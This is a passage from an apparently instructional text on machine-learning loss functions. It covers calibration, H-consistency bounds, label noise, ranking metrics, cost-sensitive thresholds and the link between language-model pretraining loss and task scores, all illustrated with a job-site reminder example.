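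Adding an intercept fixes this failure. With $f(x)=wx+b$, the team can set $w=-2/9$ and $b=11/9$, which gives scores of 1 and −1, no hinge loss and no errors. Most software adds an intercept by default, so this exact mistake is rare. A missing interaction between two features is a more likely form of the same problem and is much harder to notice.

### A model that memorises its data

Limited data can hide a problem even if the model is flexible enough. Suppose users have a 70% chance of applying to each vacancy they save. A very flexible model gives each logged case its own score, 1 if the user applied and −1 if not, so its hinge loss and error on the training data are both zero. If the same cases recurred with fresh outcomes, the model would be wrong 42% of the time, compared with 30% for sending every reminder.

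The theory of the previous section still holds, because it concerns the population. This model's hinge risk is 0.84 and the minimum is 0.6, so the bound limits its excess error to 24 percentage points, and its actual excess error is 12. The training loss of zero is a bad estimate of the model's hinge risk, and held-out data would give a much better one.

### H-consistency bounds

Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds in 2022 to give a guarantee for the hypothesis class that a team uses. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) motivates such a guarantee by noting that calibration compares a model with all possible functions, which matters little if the team can train only a restricted class. Zhong also notes that calibration describes what happens in the limit, so it gives no guarantee for the approximate minimiser that a finite sample produces.

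For every model $f$ in the class, the bound has the form

$$R(f)-R^*_{\mathcal H}+M_{\mathcal H}\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R_\varphi(f)-R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal H}+M_{\varphi,\mathcal H}\big).$$

Here $R^*_{\mathcal H}$ is the lowest error rate in the class, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero and depends on the loss and the class. The two $M$ terms are minimizability gaps, one for the 0–1 loss and one for the surrogate. To picture a gap, imagine that the team could pick a different model from the class for each kind of case. The gap is the extra expected loss from having to use one model for all of them:

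$$M_{\varphi,\mathcal H}=R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal H}-\mathbb E_x\Big[\inf_{f\in\mathcal H}C_{\eta(x)}\big(f(x)\big)\Big].$$

In the one-parameter example, a weight of 1 gives the one-day cases a hinge loss of zero, and a weight of −0.1 does the same for the ten-day cases. No single weight brings the average hinge loss over all the cases below 0.99, so the surrogate gap is 0.99. By the same reasoning, the gap for the 0–1 loss is 0.10. For hinge loss $\Gamma(t)=t$, so the bound allows the model with the lowest hinge risk to have an error rate up to 89 percentage points higher than the best model in its class. The actual difference is 80 points. With an intercept, both gaps are zero and the bound becomes useful. *Enhanced $H$-Consistency Bounds* (2024) describes the general case, a "realizable" problem, where some model in the class fits perfectly.

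This adds little to the older theory if the class can give any score to any single case, as $f(x)=wx$ can here. The gap then equals the approximation error, and the bound reduces to the ψ-transform bound in other terms. The new results are for classes whose scores have a limited range, for example because the team caps the weights. Zhong derives explicit bounds for linear models and one-layer neural networks of this kind.

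If every case has a 60% chance of an application and the class contains only scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the lowest hinge risk in the class is 0.9, while an unrestricted model could reach 0.8. A model that scores every case at 0.4 has a risk of 0.92. The older bound uses the 0.12 gap from 0.8 and permits 12 percentage points of excess error. The H-consistency bound uses the 0.02 gap from 0.9 and permits 4 points, because limiting the scores to ±0.5 changes $\Gamma(t)$ to $2t$. The model's actual excess error is zero, so both bounds are loose, but the H-consistency bound doesn't treat the extra hinge risk caused by the limit on scores as possible classification error.

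Some experiments also support judging a loss by the class of models it will train. Zhong cites tests that Long and Servedio published in 2013, in which some losses that are consistent for a particular class but not for all functions did significantly better than a loss with the usual unrestricted guarantee.

### Square-root and linear rates

The shape of $\Gamma$ near zero determines how much a further drop in surrogate risk lowers the permitted error. The ψ-transforms in the previous section give hinge loss a linear rate and the logistic, exponential and truncated quadratic losses a square-root rate. Cutting the quantity inside $\Gamma$ by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the permitted error by a factor of 100 with hinge loss, but only by a factor of about 10 with the others. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) that the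 square-root rate is unavoidable for smooth margin losses that curve at zero.

The reason is visible in a case with a chance of $\eta = (1+\theta)/2$. Moving the score a small distance $\alpha$ from zero in the right direction changes the conditional risk by about

$$-|\varphi'(0)|\,\theta\,\alpha+\tfrac12\varphi''(0)\,\alpha^2 .$$

If the loss is curved at zero, the curvature term stops the improvement early, so the gain is proportional to $\theta^2$. If the loss is straight around zero, that term vanishes and the score can move a fixed distance, so the gain is proportional to $\theta$. At odds of 51 to 49, a score of zero has an excess logistic risk of about 0.0002 and an excess hinge risk of 0.02.

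Hinge loss has a drawback of its own, a kink at a margin of 1, which slows gradient methods. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, propose a convex loss that is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1, as hinge loss is, but curves smoothly on either side. With a logistic tail, it is

$$\bar\varphi(\alpha)=\begin{cases}2\ln(1+e^{-1-\alpha})+2 & \text{if } \alpha<-1,\\ 1+2\ln2-\alpha & \text{if } -1\le\alpha\le1,\\ 2\ln(1+e^{1-\alpha}) & \text{if } \alpha>1.\end{cases}$$

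The slopes match at both joins, so the loss is differentiable everywhere. For binary classification with a class of models that can give any score to any case, Mohri and Zhong prove a linear bound with $\Gamma(t)=t$. The bound holds because a wrong-side score can do no better than a score of zero, and moving the score from zero to 1 along the straight section lowers the conditional risk by $\theta$. A wrong-side score therefore adds at least $\theta$ to the surrogate risk.

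After $T$ steps of gradient descent on a convex problem, the standard bound on excess loss shrinks like $1/T$ if the loss is smooth and like $1/\sqrt T$ if it has kinks. The resulting bound on excess error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ for both logistic and hinge loss, though for different reasons, and like $1/T$ for the linear-core loss. Cao and colleagues had already obtained linear rates from smooth convex losses in 2025. Mohri and Zhong say that this earlier method gives an explicit formula only for two classes, where it is a special case of their own.

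A better rate helps little if the minimizability gap is large, because the argument of $\Gamma$ includes this gap as well as the estimation error. No amount of training removes the gap.

### Convex losses and random label noise

Suppose a fault in the job site's logs flips each label with a probability of 10%. The best decision in every case stays the same, because the true label is still more likely. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that training can still fail. Their theorem covers every convex loss that has a continuous derivative, never increases as the margin grows, slopes downward at a margin of zero and approaches zero for large margins. These include the logistic, exponential and truncated quadratic losses. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and 50%, there are three points that a linear model can separate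 perfectly, but the linear model with the lowest average loss on the noisy labels gets half the clean cases wrong. Stopping training early or limiting the size of the weights does not always prevent this.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) describes a dataset with two features and four equally common cases: one at $(1,0)$, one at $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ and two at $(\gamma,-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The true label is always +1. The model is $v_1x_1+v_2x_2$, without an intercept, and the weights $(1,0)$ classify every case correctly.

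With logistic loss and 10% noise, the expected loss on each case is lowest at a score of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The case at $(1,0)$ has score $v_1$, so it keeps $v_1$ near 2.2. When $\gamma=0.01$, $v_1$ adds only about 0.02 to the scores of the other three cases, and only a large $v_2$ can change those scores much. Raising $v_2$ lifts the score at $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ five times as fast as it lowers the score of each case at $(\gamma,-\gamma)$, so the total loss falls. The minimum is at weights of about 2.3 and 18.8.

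| Clean case | Score at the minimum | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 2.32 | Right |
| $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ | 0.96 | Right |
| $(\gamma,-\gamma)$, twice | −0.16 | Wrong |

The expected loss at this minimum is 0.568. Weights of 2.3 and 0 would classify every clean case correctly, but their expected loss is higher, at 0.594. The theorem doesn't cover hinge loss, because hinge loss has a kink, but minimizing it on these four cases produces the same two mistakes.

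This is consistent with calibration. The linear class contains a rule with the lowest possible error, so the minimizability gap for the 0–1 loss is zero. But no linear model without an intercept can score all four cases at 2.2, which would give the lowest possible expected surrogate loss, 0.325. The best such model's loss is about 0.24 higher, and that difference is the surrogate gap. A team that wants the guarantee has to check that its model can represent the ideal scores, which is a stronger requirement than representing the right decisions.

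Adding an intercept would fix the problem on these data, since all the ideal scores are equal. It would not help if the data also included a mirror image of each case, with the features negated and the label reversed. By symmetry, the lowest loss would then be at an intercept of zero, and the model would again be wrong half the time.

Researchers have responded by changing either the loss or the model. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) examines a version of the problem with 21 features, in which a majority vote of the features is always right before noise is added. Boosting with logistic loss fails on it because mislabelled cases with large margins get a lot of weight in training, while each case the model needs to correct gets little. A non-convex loss can limit that weight by flattening out for very negative margins, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014)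 reports experiments favouring one such method, BrownBoost. However, a non-convex loss can have local minima that are not global.

In 2015, Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson kept the loss convex but let it fall below zero. Their "unhinged" loss is $1-\alpha$ at margin $\alpha$, and if the length of the weight vector is limited, random label noise does not change which linear classifier minimises it. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a three-point example on which this classifier is wrong half the time even without noise. Raising the margin of a case that is already right lowers the unhinged loss as much as raising the margin of a wrong one by the same amount. The resulting weights point towards the average of $yx$, which had the wrong sign in the one-parameter example. Long and Servedio add that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

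Mansour and colleagues attribute the failure to the linear model. They prove that a boosting method using the same kind of convex loss learns the best possible rule on Long and Servedio's data, at any noise level, if it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers instead of linear ones. This is the most convincing of the replies, because it changes only the model and the failure disappears. But they assume that training covers every possible case, so their result doesn't show how much data the richer model would need.

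Real labelling mistakes are also rarely uniform. Mohri and Zhong tested their loss using one standard neural network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They concentrated the label noise on ambiguous images and compared a one-sided version of their linear-core loss with cross-entropy, which extends logistic loss to several classes. With 30% noise, test accuracy was 80.5% with the linear-core version and 77.8% with cross-entropy; with 60% noise, it was 39.9% and 37.5%. They report one figure per setting, without any measure of variation between runs, and no result for clean labels. The linear-core loss also meets every condition of Long and Servedio's theorem, so a linear model trained with it can fail under uniform noise as badly as one trained with logistic loss.

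### Several classes

A multiclass model gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. As Ávila Pires and Szepesvári describe it, a loss is calibrated in this setting if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a $\delta(\varepsilon)>0$ such that an excess conditional risk below $\delta(\varepsilon)$ guarantees an excess error below $\varepsilon$. Tewari and Bartlett showed in 2007 that some natural multiclass extensions of calibrated two-class losses don't have this property.

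The best-known example is the Crammer–Singer hinge loss, which compares the score of the true class with the highest score among the others:

$$\max\!\big(0,\;1+\max_{j\ne y}s_j-s_y\big).$$

Suppose the job site predicts whether a user will apply to a vacancy, save it or dismiss it, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1 whatever happens. Now let some class $k$, with probability $p_k$, lead the runner-up by $m$. The loss is at least $1-m$ if $k$ occurs and at least $1+m$ otherwise, so the expected loss is at least

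$$p_k(1-m)+(1-p_k)(1+m)=1+(1-2p_k)\,m .$$

If no class has a probability above one half, this expected loss is never below 1. In the example, any lead $m$ adds at least $0.2m$ to the expected loss, so the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The prediction then depends on how the software breaks ties, and if it picks "save" or "dismiss", the error rate is 70% instead of 60%. With only two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least one half, so this problem doesn't arise.

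Cross-entropy ranks the classes correctly. Its ideal scores are the logarithms of the probabilities plus any constant, so "apply" leads the other two by $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or about 0.29. But the expected cross-entropy is 1.089 for the ideal scores and 1.099 for equal scores, so a model can be within 0.01 of the minimum and still have 10 points of excess error.

A team that prefers hinge loss can use the version by Lee and colleagues (2004), for which Ávila Pires and Szepesvári derive the function $\delta$. This version penalises the score of every class except the true one and requires the scores to sum to zero. With a penalty of $\max(0,1+s_j)$ for each wrong class, the scores $(2,-1,-1)$ have an expected loss of 1.8 in the example, compared with 2 for equal scores, and "apply" has the highest score.

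Mohri and Zhong also claim a linear bound for more than two classes, using a sum of linear-core losses over pairs. Their proof assumes that one set of scores can give every pair its ideal margin. With a logistic tail, the ideal margin between classes with probabilities $p>q$ is $1+\ln(p/q)$. For three classes with different probabilities, the ideal margins from first to second and from second to third add up to one more than the ideal margin from first to third. No set of scores can therefore give all three pairs their ideal margins, so the claim needs a different proof.

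### Checks to run

A team can't compute the minimizability gap on real data, because it depends on the true probability in each case. It can look for signs of a large gap, starting by training a richer model on the same data with the same loss, for example by adding an intercept or interactions between features, or by replacing a linear model with boosted trees. If the held-out loss and error both drop clearly, the original model class was too small. If only the training loss drops, the richer model is probably memorising, and the team needs more data or stronger regularisation before it can draw a conclusion about the class. The richer model need not go into production.

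The second check is to train the original model with another loss and compare held-out error rather than the loss values, which are on different scales. A large difference in error means that the choice of loss matters for this model, and the team should find out which cases changed. Similar errors are weaker evidence, because different losses can fail in the same way. In the one-parameter example, every convex calibrated loss chooses a negative weight, and on Long and Servedio's data, hinge and logistic loss make the same mistakes. The team should therefore include a trivial rule in the comparison, such as sending every reminder, which would have beaten the one-parameter model by 80 points.

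Finally, the team can save the model at regular intervals during training and plot held-out error against held-out loss, with one point for each saved model. Ideally, both fall together. If training in the one-parameter example starts at $w=1$, the error stays at 10% while the loss falls from 1.10 to just above 1, then jumps to 90% as the loss continues down to 0.99. The training loss alone would show only steady progress. A small rise in error partway through is less worrying, since this can happen even with a calibrated loss and a model that can represent the ideal scores. If the error is still above its earlier level when the loss has levelled off, the team should investigate, ideally by trying the richer model first.

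## Fitting the loss and the decision rule to the validation metric

Classification calibration concerns the 0–1 loss, but many teams choose between models using a different metric. The job site uses a ranking metric for its lists, and for its reminders it might care more about missed applications than about unwanted messages. A model trained for accuracy can do badly on such metrics. Sometimes the loss is the cause, but often the model's scores are good and the team has only used the wrong rule to turn them into decisions, which is much easier to fix than the loss.

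### Unequal costs

Suppose the team decides that an unwanted reminder (a false positive) costs 1 unit and a missed application (a false negative) costs 9. If the chance of an application is $\eta$, sending a reminder has an expected cost of $(1-\eta)c_{FP}$, and not sending one has an expected cost of $\eta\,c_{FN}$. Sending is cheaper when $(1-\eta)c_{FP} < \eta\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to

$$\eta > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}} .$$

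If sending an unsuitable vacancy has a loss of 1 and failing to send a suitable one has a loss of 9, the threshold for sending is 0.1. For a vacancy with a 30% chance of being suitable, sending it has an expected loss of 0.7, and not sending it has an expected loss of 2.7. The most accurate rule would not send it, which makes the expected loss almost four times as high.

The team can also build the costs into training, for example by multiplying the loss on users who apply by 9. In 2012 Scott extended classification calibration to such label-dependent costs. One family he studied uses the loss $\varphi(s)$ at score $s$ for users who apply and $\beta\varphi(-\gamma s)$ for those who don't, where $\beta$ scales the loss and $\gamma$ stretches the score. At a score of zero, the conditional risk has slope

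$$\varphi'(0)\,\big[\eta-\beta\gamma(1-\eta)\big].$$

For a convex loss with $\varphi'(0)<0$, the ideal score is positive exactly when $\eta$ exceeds $\beta\gamma/(1+\beta\gamma)$. To get a threshold of 0.1, the team can adjust either constant so that $\beta\gamma = 1/9$. Scott also proved that a low excess surrogate risk then limits the excess cost, just as it limits excess error when costs are equal.

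The team could easily correct for costs twice. If it gives applications nine times the weight in logistic loss and also moves the cut-off on the model's output from 0.5 to 0.1, the effective threshold is 1/82, or about 1.2%. The site would then send reminders for vacancies with a 2% chance of an application, at an expected cost of 0.98 each, compared with 0.18 for not sending one.

### Proper losses

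A team that expects its costs to change can train for probabilities and choose the threshold later. A loss on probability forecasts is proper if forecasting the true probability $\eta$ gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Log loss, which is logistic loss written in terms of the forecast $p$, is strictly proper because its expected value, $-\eta\ln p-(1-\eta)\ln(1-p)$, is lowest only at $p=\eta$. Squared error is also strictly proper, but absolute error is not proper. If the true probability is 30%, the expected absolute error is $0.3(1-p)+0.7p = 0.3+0.4p$, which is lowest when the forecast is zero.

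The same approach works for decisions with more than two options. *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2019) separates learning from a "decoding" step that picks the output with the lowest estimated cost. A trained model that estimates the probability of every label works with any table of costs if the decoding step is changed to match. Logistic loss allows this, but hinge loss doesn't give probabilities.

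Forecasts are never exactly right, so a lower log loss doesn't guarantee lower costs at the threshold in use. A proper loss adds up cost-weighted errors over all possible thresholds, including many that the site will never use. Suppose half the saved vacancies have an 8% chance of an application and half have a 60% chance. Model A forecasts 12% and 60%, and model B forecasts 8% and 30%. A's log loss is only 0.004 above the minimum, while B's is 0.096 above it. But at a threshold of 10%, B's forecasts lead to the right decision for both groups, while A's lead the site to send reminders for the 8% group, at an expected cost of 0.92 per vacancy rather than the 0.72 expected without a reminder. The team should therefore compute both the cost and the log loss on held-out data.

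### F1

F1 is a common metric when one class is rare. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reminders that went to users who apply, and recall, the share of users who apply that got a reminder. In terms of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Unlike an error rate, F1 is not an average over cases. A batch of reminders with one true positive and no errors has an F1 of 1, while a batch with one true positive, eight false positives and no false negatives has an F1 of 0.2. The average of the two scores is 0.6, but the F1 of the combined batches is 4/12, or 0.33. The effect of one decision on F1 depends on the outcomes of all the others, so F1 can't be written as a sum of fixed per-case losses.

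The best threshold still has a simple form. Let $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ be shares of the population. The denominator is then the share of cases that get a reminder plus the share in which the user applies. If the site extends its reminders to a further small share $\varepsilon$ of cases with chance $\eta$, the numerator grows by $2\eta\varepsilon$ and the denominator by $\varepsilon$. A fraction rises when the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction itself, so F1 rises if $2\eta > F_1$. At the highest attainable value, $F^*$, no such change can help, and the site should send a reminder when

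$$\eta > F^*/2 .$$

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, show that when a classifier outputs accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum achievable F1. Since F1 is at most 1, this threshold is never above one half.

Suppose 10% of saved vacancies have a 40% chance of an application, 20% have a 20% chance and the remaining 70% have a 2% chance.

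| Vacancies that get reminders | F1 |
|---|---|
| None (threshold of 50%) | 0 |
| 40% chance | 0.412 |
| 40% and 20% chance | 0.406 |
| All | 0.172 |

The best F1 is 0.412, so the threshold is half that, 0.206, and the vacancies with a 20% chance fall just below it. If the chance in the largest group rises from 2% to 6%, the best F1 falls to 0.379 and the threshold to 0.19. The site should then send reminders for the 20% group, although nothing about those vacancies has changed.

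This is hard to justify if every unwanted reminder does the same harm. Lipton and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a classifier that has learned nothing gets its best F1 by labelling every case positive. If 1% of users apply, that policy sends everyone a reminder and gets an F1 of about 0.02. A team that can estimate the harm its errors cause should minimise that instead, and use F1 only when it can't.

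The team can choose a threshold without knowing $F^*$ in advance by trying the possible values on held-out data and keeping the one with the highest F1. The scores don't need to be accurate probabilities either. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks cases in the same order as their true probabilities gives the best F1 at some threshold.

### AUC

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. The job site's ranking score is AUC computed among each user's own vacancies. Only the order of the scores matters, so the site doesn't need to set a threshold, and its logistic model would rank perfectly if it reached its ideal scores.

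Many teams instead train on pairs, applying a loss $\varphi$ to the score of an applied-for vacancy minus the score of an ignored one. In 2015 Gao and Zhou proved that such a loss is consistent with AUC if $\varphi$ is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. Consistency means that as the pairwise surrogate risk approaches its minimum, AUC approaches its maximum. Logistic and exponential loss meet these conditions. Hinge loss is inconsistent with AUC even though it is calibrated for the 0–1 loss.

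Hinge loss fails to rank three equally common vacancies correctly when their chances are 2%, 3% and 3.5%. For any two of them, the expected hinge loss is lowest when the better vacancy scores exactly 1 point higher. All three gaps can't be 1, because the gap between the best and the worst is the sum of the other two. The total loss is lowest when the 3% and 3.5% vacancies tie, one point above the 2% vacancy, so the order of the top two is lost. With logistic loss, the ideal gap for each pair is the difference between their log-odds. These gaps add up, so one set of scores can give every pair its ideal gap.

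### NDCG

AUC treats a mistake at the bottom of a list like one at the top, where users are more likely to look. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives the top more weight. If the item in position $i$ has relevance grade $r_i$, a common definition is

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i \frac{2^{r_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

and NDCG divides this by the DCG of the best possible order. Suppose the job site gives a grade of 3 to a vacancy that the user applied to, 2 to one the user saved, 1 to one the user only clicked on and 0 to one the user ignored.

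| Position | Outcome | Gain, $2^{r}-1$ | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applied | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | Saved | 3 | 0.631 | 1.893 |
| 3 | Ignored | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Clicked | 1 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The total is 9.323. Swapping the last two vacancies would give the best possible total, 9.393, so NDCG is 0.993. If only the first two were out of order instead, NDCG would fall to 0.843.

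Early theoretical results on convex losses for ranking were negative. In 2010 Duchi, Mackey and Jordan studied a related metric for data consisting of preferences between items. The metric is a weighted count of the pairs ranked in the wrong order. They found that many common convex losses are inconsistent with it, even when the preferences contain little noise. They also showed that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no surrogate that can be minimised efficiently is consistent in general. In 2012 Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved that no convex function of the scores is calibrated for that metric, or for average precision or expected reciprocal rank, two popular metrics for search engines.

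NDCG is easier to fit. Define an item's normalised gain as its gain divided by the best possible DCG. For a given user, expected NDCG is then the sum over positions of the discount times the expected normalised gain of the item in that position. Sorting items by expected normalised gain therefore maximises expected NDCG, and a model can learn this quantity with squared error. Cossock and Zhang proved a similar result for DCG in 2008. In 2011 Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang characterised the losses that are consistent with NDCG, found that several popular losses were inconsistent, and showed how to modify them.

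The normalisation in NDCG can change which order is best. For example, a list might contain two vacancies, one that the user will certainly save (a gain of 3) and one that the user is equally likely to apply to or ignore (an average gain of 3.5). Putting the uncertain vacancy first gives a higher expected DCG (5.39 against 5.21), but putting the certain one first gives a higher expected NDCG (0.92 against 0.82). A model trained to predict raw gains would put the uncertain vacancy first, which is the wrong order for NDCG.

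### Three procedures and what they cost

Training a model to predict probabilities and then setting the decision rule takes the least compute, because one training run serves any threshold. But it depends on the model representing the probabilities well, or at least their order. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes a test on 100,000 examples from Galaxy, an artificial, highly imbalanced distribution where the best possible F1 is 67.5%. With tuned thresholds, two kinds of support vector machine reached this limit, but logistic regression reached only 56.5%. A larger sample would not have helped, because the true probabilities followed a curved pattern that logistic regression couldn't represent.

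A loss built for the metric can help when a model is limited in this way. For example, weighting mistakes by their costs makes the model fit best where it affects decisions at the chosen threshold. But the team then has to retrain whenever the costs change, and can no longer read the scores as probabilities. Pairwise losses also require more computation. If 0.45% of 80,000 training cases are applications, the 360 positives and 79,640 negatives form almost 29 million pairs across all users, so teams usually have to sample from them. Teams also still have to set the decision rule after training with a special loss. On Galaxy, the best F1 without threshold tuning was 58.0%, from a cost-sensitive support vector machine, even though one of the other methods, SVM<sup>perf</sup>, trains on a bound for F1 itself.

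The remaining option is to search directly for the parameters that give the best value of the metric. This works very well with one parameter, as in threshold tuning. In the earlier reminder model with a single weight, counting mistakes at each weight would have avoided the failure that every convex calibrated loss produced. With many parameters, the search becomes intractable for the same reasons as with the 0–1 loss, so practical methods replace the metric with a bound or a smoothed version. This replacement is another surrogate and needs its own proof of consistency. For example, the structured support vector machine builds the task's error penalties into a hinge-type loss, which Nowak-Vila and colleagues note is inconsistent.

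Direct search also overfits easily when positives are rare. At the same application rate, 20,000 held-out cases contain about 90 applications, so a recall of around 50% typically varies by about 5 percentage points by chance. The best of several hundred thresholds will look better than it is, so the team needs a second held-out set for the final figure.

For most teams, a proper loss with a tuned decision rule is the right starting point. If the result is poor, a richer model can improve the metric while keeping the probabilities usable, so it is worth trying before a loss designed for the metric.

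### Pretraining loss and task scores in language models

No comparable theory covers the largest models in use. Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by minimising cross-entropy on a huge collection of text. They then judge it on downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions, where the training loss doesn't directly measure performance. Whether a lower pretraining loss means better task scores is an empirical question, and papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree.

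The most favourable evidence comes from models trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Checkpoints with the same pretraining data and similar loss on general text also had similar loss on the correct answers to test questions. This held even between transformers and Mamba, a quite different architecture, but changing the pretraining data shifted the relation substantially. However, loss on the correct answer does not measure accuracy, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, one group of Mamba models followed the predicted loss curve closely without ever doing better than guessing.

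Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that task scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell in only 18 of them (39%). In the others, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. The results also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 collection when the validation text was C4, but later when it was computer code.

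Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from the amount of computation used in training. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. On models larger than those it was fitted to, the direct formula had a mean relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% to 6.7% for predicting the loss first and then accuracy from the loss. In a separate breakdown over all twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was 4.7%, and its error on one coding task was 13%. Loss and accuracy were closely related in these experiments ($R^2$ above 0.95), and Krajewski and colleagues say the two-step method did worse because errors compound from one step to the next.

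The second reply is that averaging the loss discards useful information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for standard formulas based on average loss, even though those formulas were given the true later losses. The network picked the better of two models 76.6% of the time, against about 64% for the formulas. On eight of ten benchmarks, a version that used only earlier accuracies beat one that also used average token probabilities.

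In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) accept loss as a guide to capability when the pretraining data stay fixed, but say that changing the data breaks the correspondence between the two. When they compared two placements of a transformer's normalisation layers, accuracy on several simple tasks followed the same curve against loss for both. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports a single curve across model sizes and several ways of stretching limited data.

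Even if accuracy follows a single curve over a wide range of losses, that curve doesn't reliably rank models with similar losses, which are the ones a team usually has to compare. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two models with 130 million parameters had validation losses that differed by 0.017 and average accuracies of 41.7% and 42.0%. Each was more accurate on some of the seven tasks. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained with altered text had higher mean accuracy than the baseline, but the one with the lowest loss ranked second. Differences this small are probably noise.

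Other disagreements between loss and metric look systematic. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, studied models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, or "experts". Adding experts while keeping the number used per token constant steadily reduced both training and validation loss. Scores on factual recall improved too, but scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved up to a point and then got worse. Further training with reinforcement learning did not remove this pattern. The decline on GSM8K did not show in the loss, and an average over all tasks could easily hide it too.

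In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. They chose the best value once by validation loss after pretraining and once by average score on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning (further training on the task).

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay by loss | Best after fine-tuning |
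|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Selecting by loss gave too low a value in four of the five cases and never too high, which would be an odd pattern for noise. Architecture may also matter more than the favourable results suggest. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256 layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

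These results support using pretraining loss to discard clearly worse models trained on the same data, but not using it alone to choose between close candidates, different datasets, or models that will get further training. Almost all the models are small by 2026 standards, so it's unclear how far either conclusion applies to the largest ones.

### Signs of a break

The clearest sign of a mismatch between the loss and the metric is that the checkpoint with the best loss is not the one with the best metric. The team can check this by redrawing the previous section's plot of saved models with the metric in place of the error. If the best checkpoints differ, the team should retrain the leading candidates with a few different random seeds. A real mismatch will keep the same candidate ahead on the metric, whereas noise will usually change the order from run to run. If the mismatch is real, the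 team should select on the metric and find out which cases or tasks account for the difference.

If moving the threshold alone greatly improves the validation metric, that suggests the problem was the decision rule. The model was already adequate, and retraining it with another loss would have been wasted effort. If two models swap ranks when the team measures loss on a different validation set, the team can't use loss to choose between them until it knows which set resembles the cases it cares about.

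Rising validation loss with stable accuracy is harder to interpret. Suppose a reminder model gives every case a score of 2 or −2 and is right 85% of the time in each group. Its average logistic loss is 0.43. After more training, those scores become 6 and −6. The decisions at a cut-off of zero are unchanged, as are accuracy, F1 and AUC, but the loss rises to 0.90 because the model is far more confident in its mistakes.

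This is harmless if the site uses only the sign or order of the scores, but it does damage if the site applies the 10% threshold for costs of 1 and 9. Users in the low-scoring group have a 15% chance of applying, so they should get reminders. The earlier model puts that chance at 12%, so the site sends reminders at an expected cost of 0.85 per user. The later model puts it at 0.25%, so the site sends nothing and the expected cost rises to 1.35. The team could fix this by going back to the earlier checkpoint or by dividing the later model's scores by about 3.5, a constant it can estimate on held-out data.

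## Testing whether a better validation score improves the product

A model can have a suitable loss, a well-chosen threshold and an excellent validation score, and still not improve the product. The job site's ranking score, for example, can't show whether applications were the right thing to predict, and it leaves out every vacancy the user never saw. Only a live test can show whether the model improves the product, but a team can find some faults before running one.

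### When the label is wrong

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The training loss and the validation metric normally use the same kind of label, but on different examples. If the label is a poor substitute for what the team cares about, both numbers improve as the model gets better at predicting the wrong thing. More held-out data would not help, because its labels would have the same fault.

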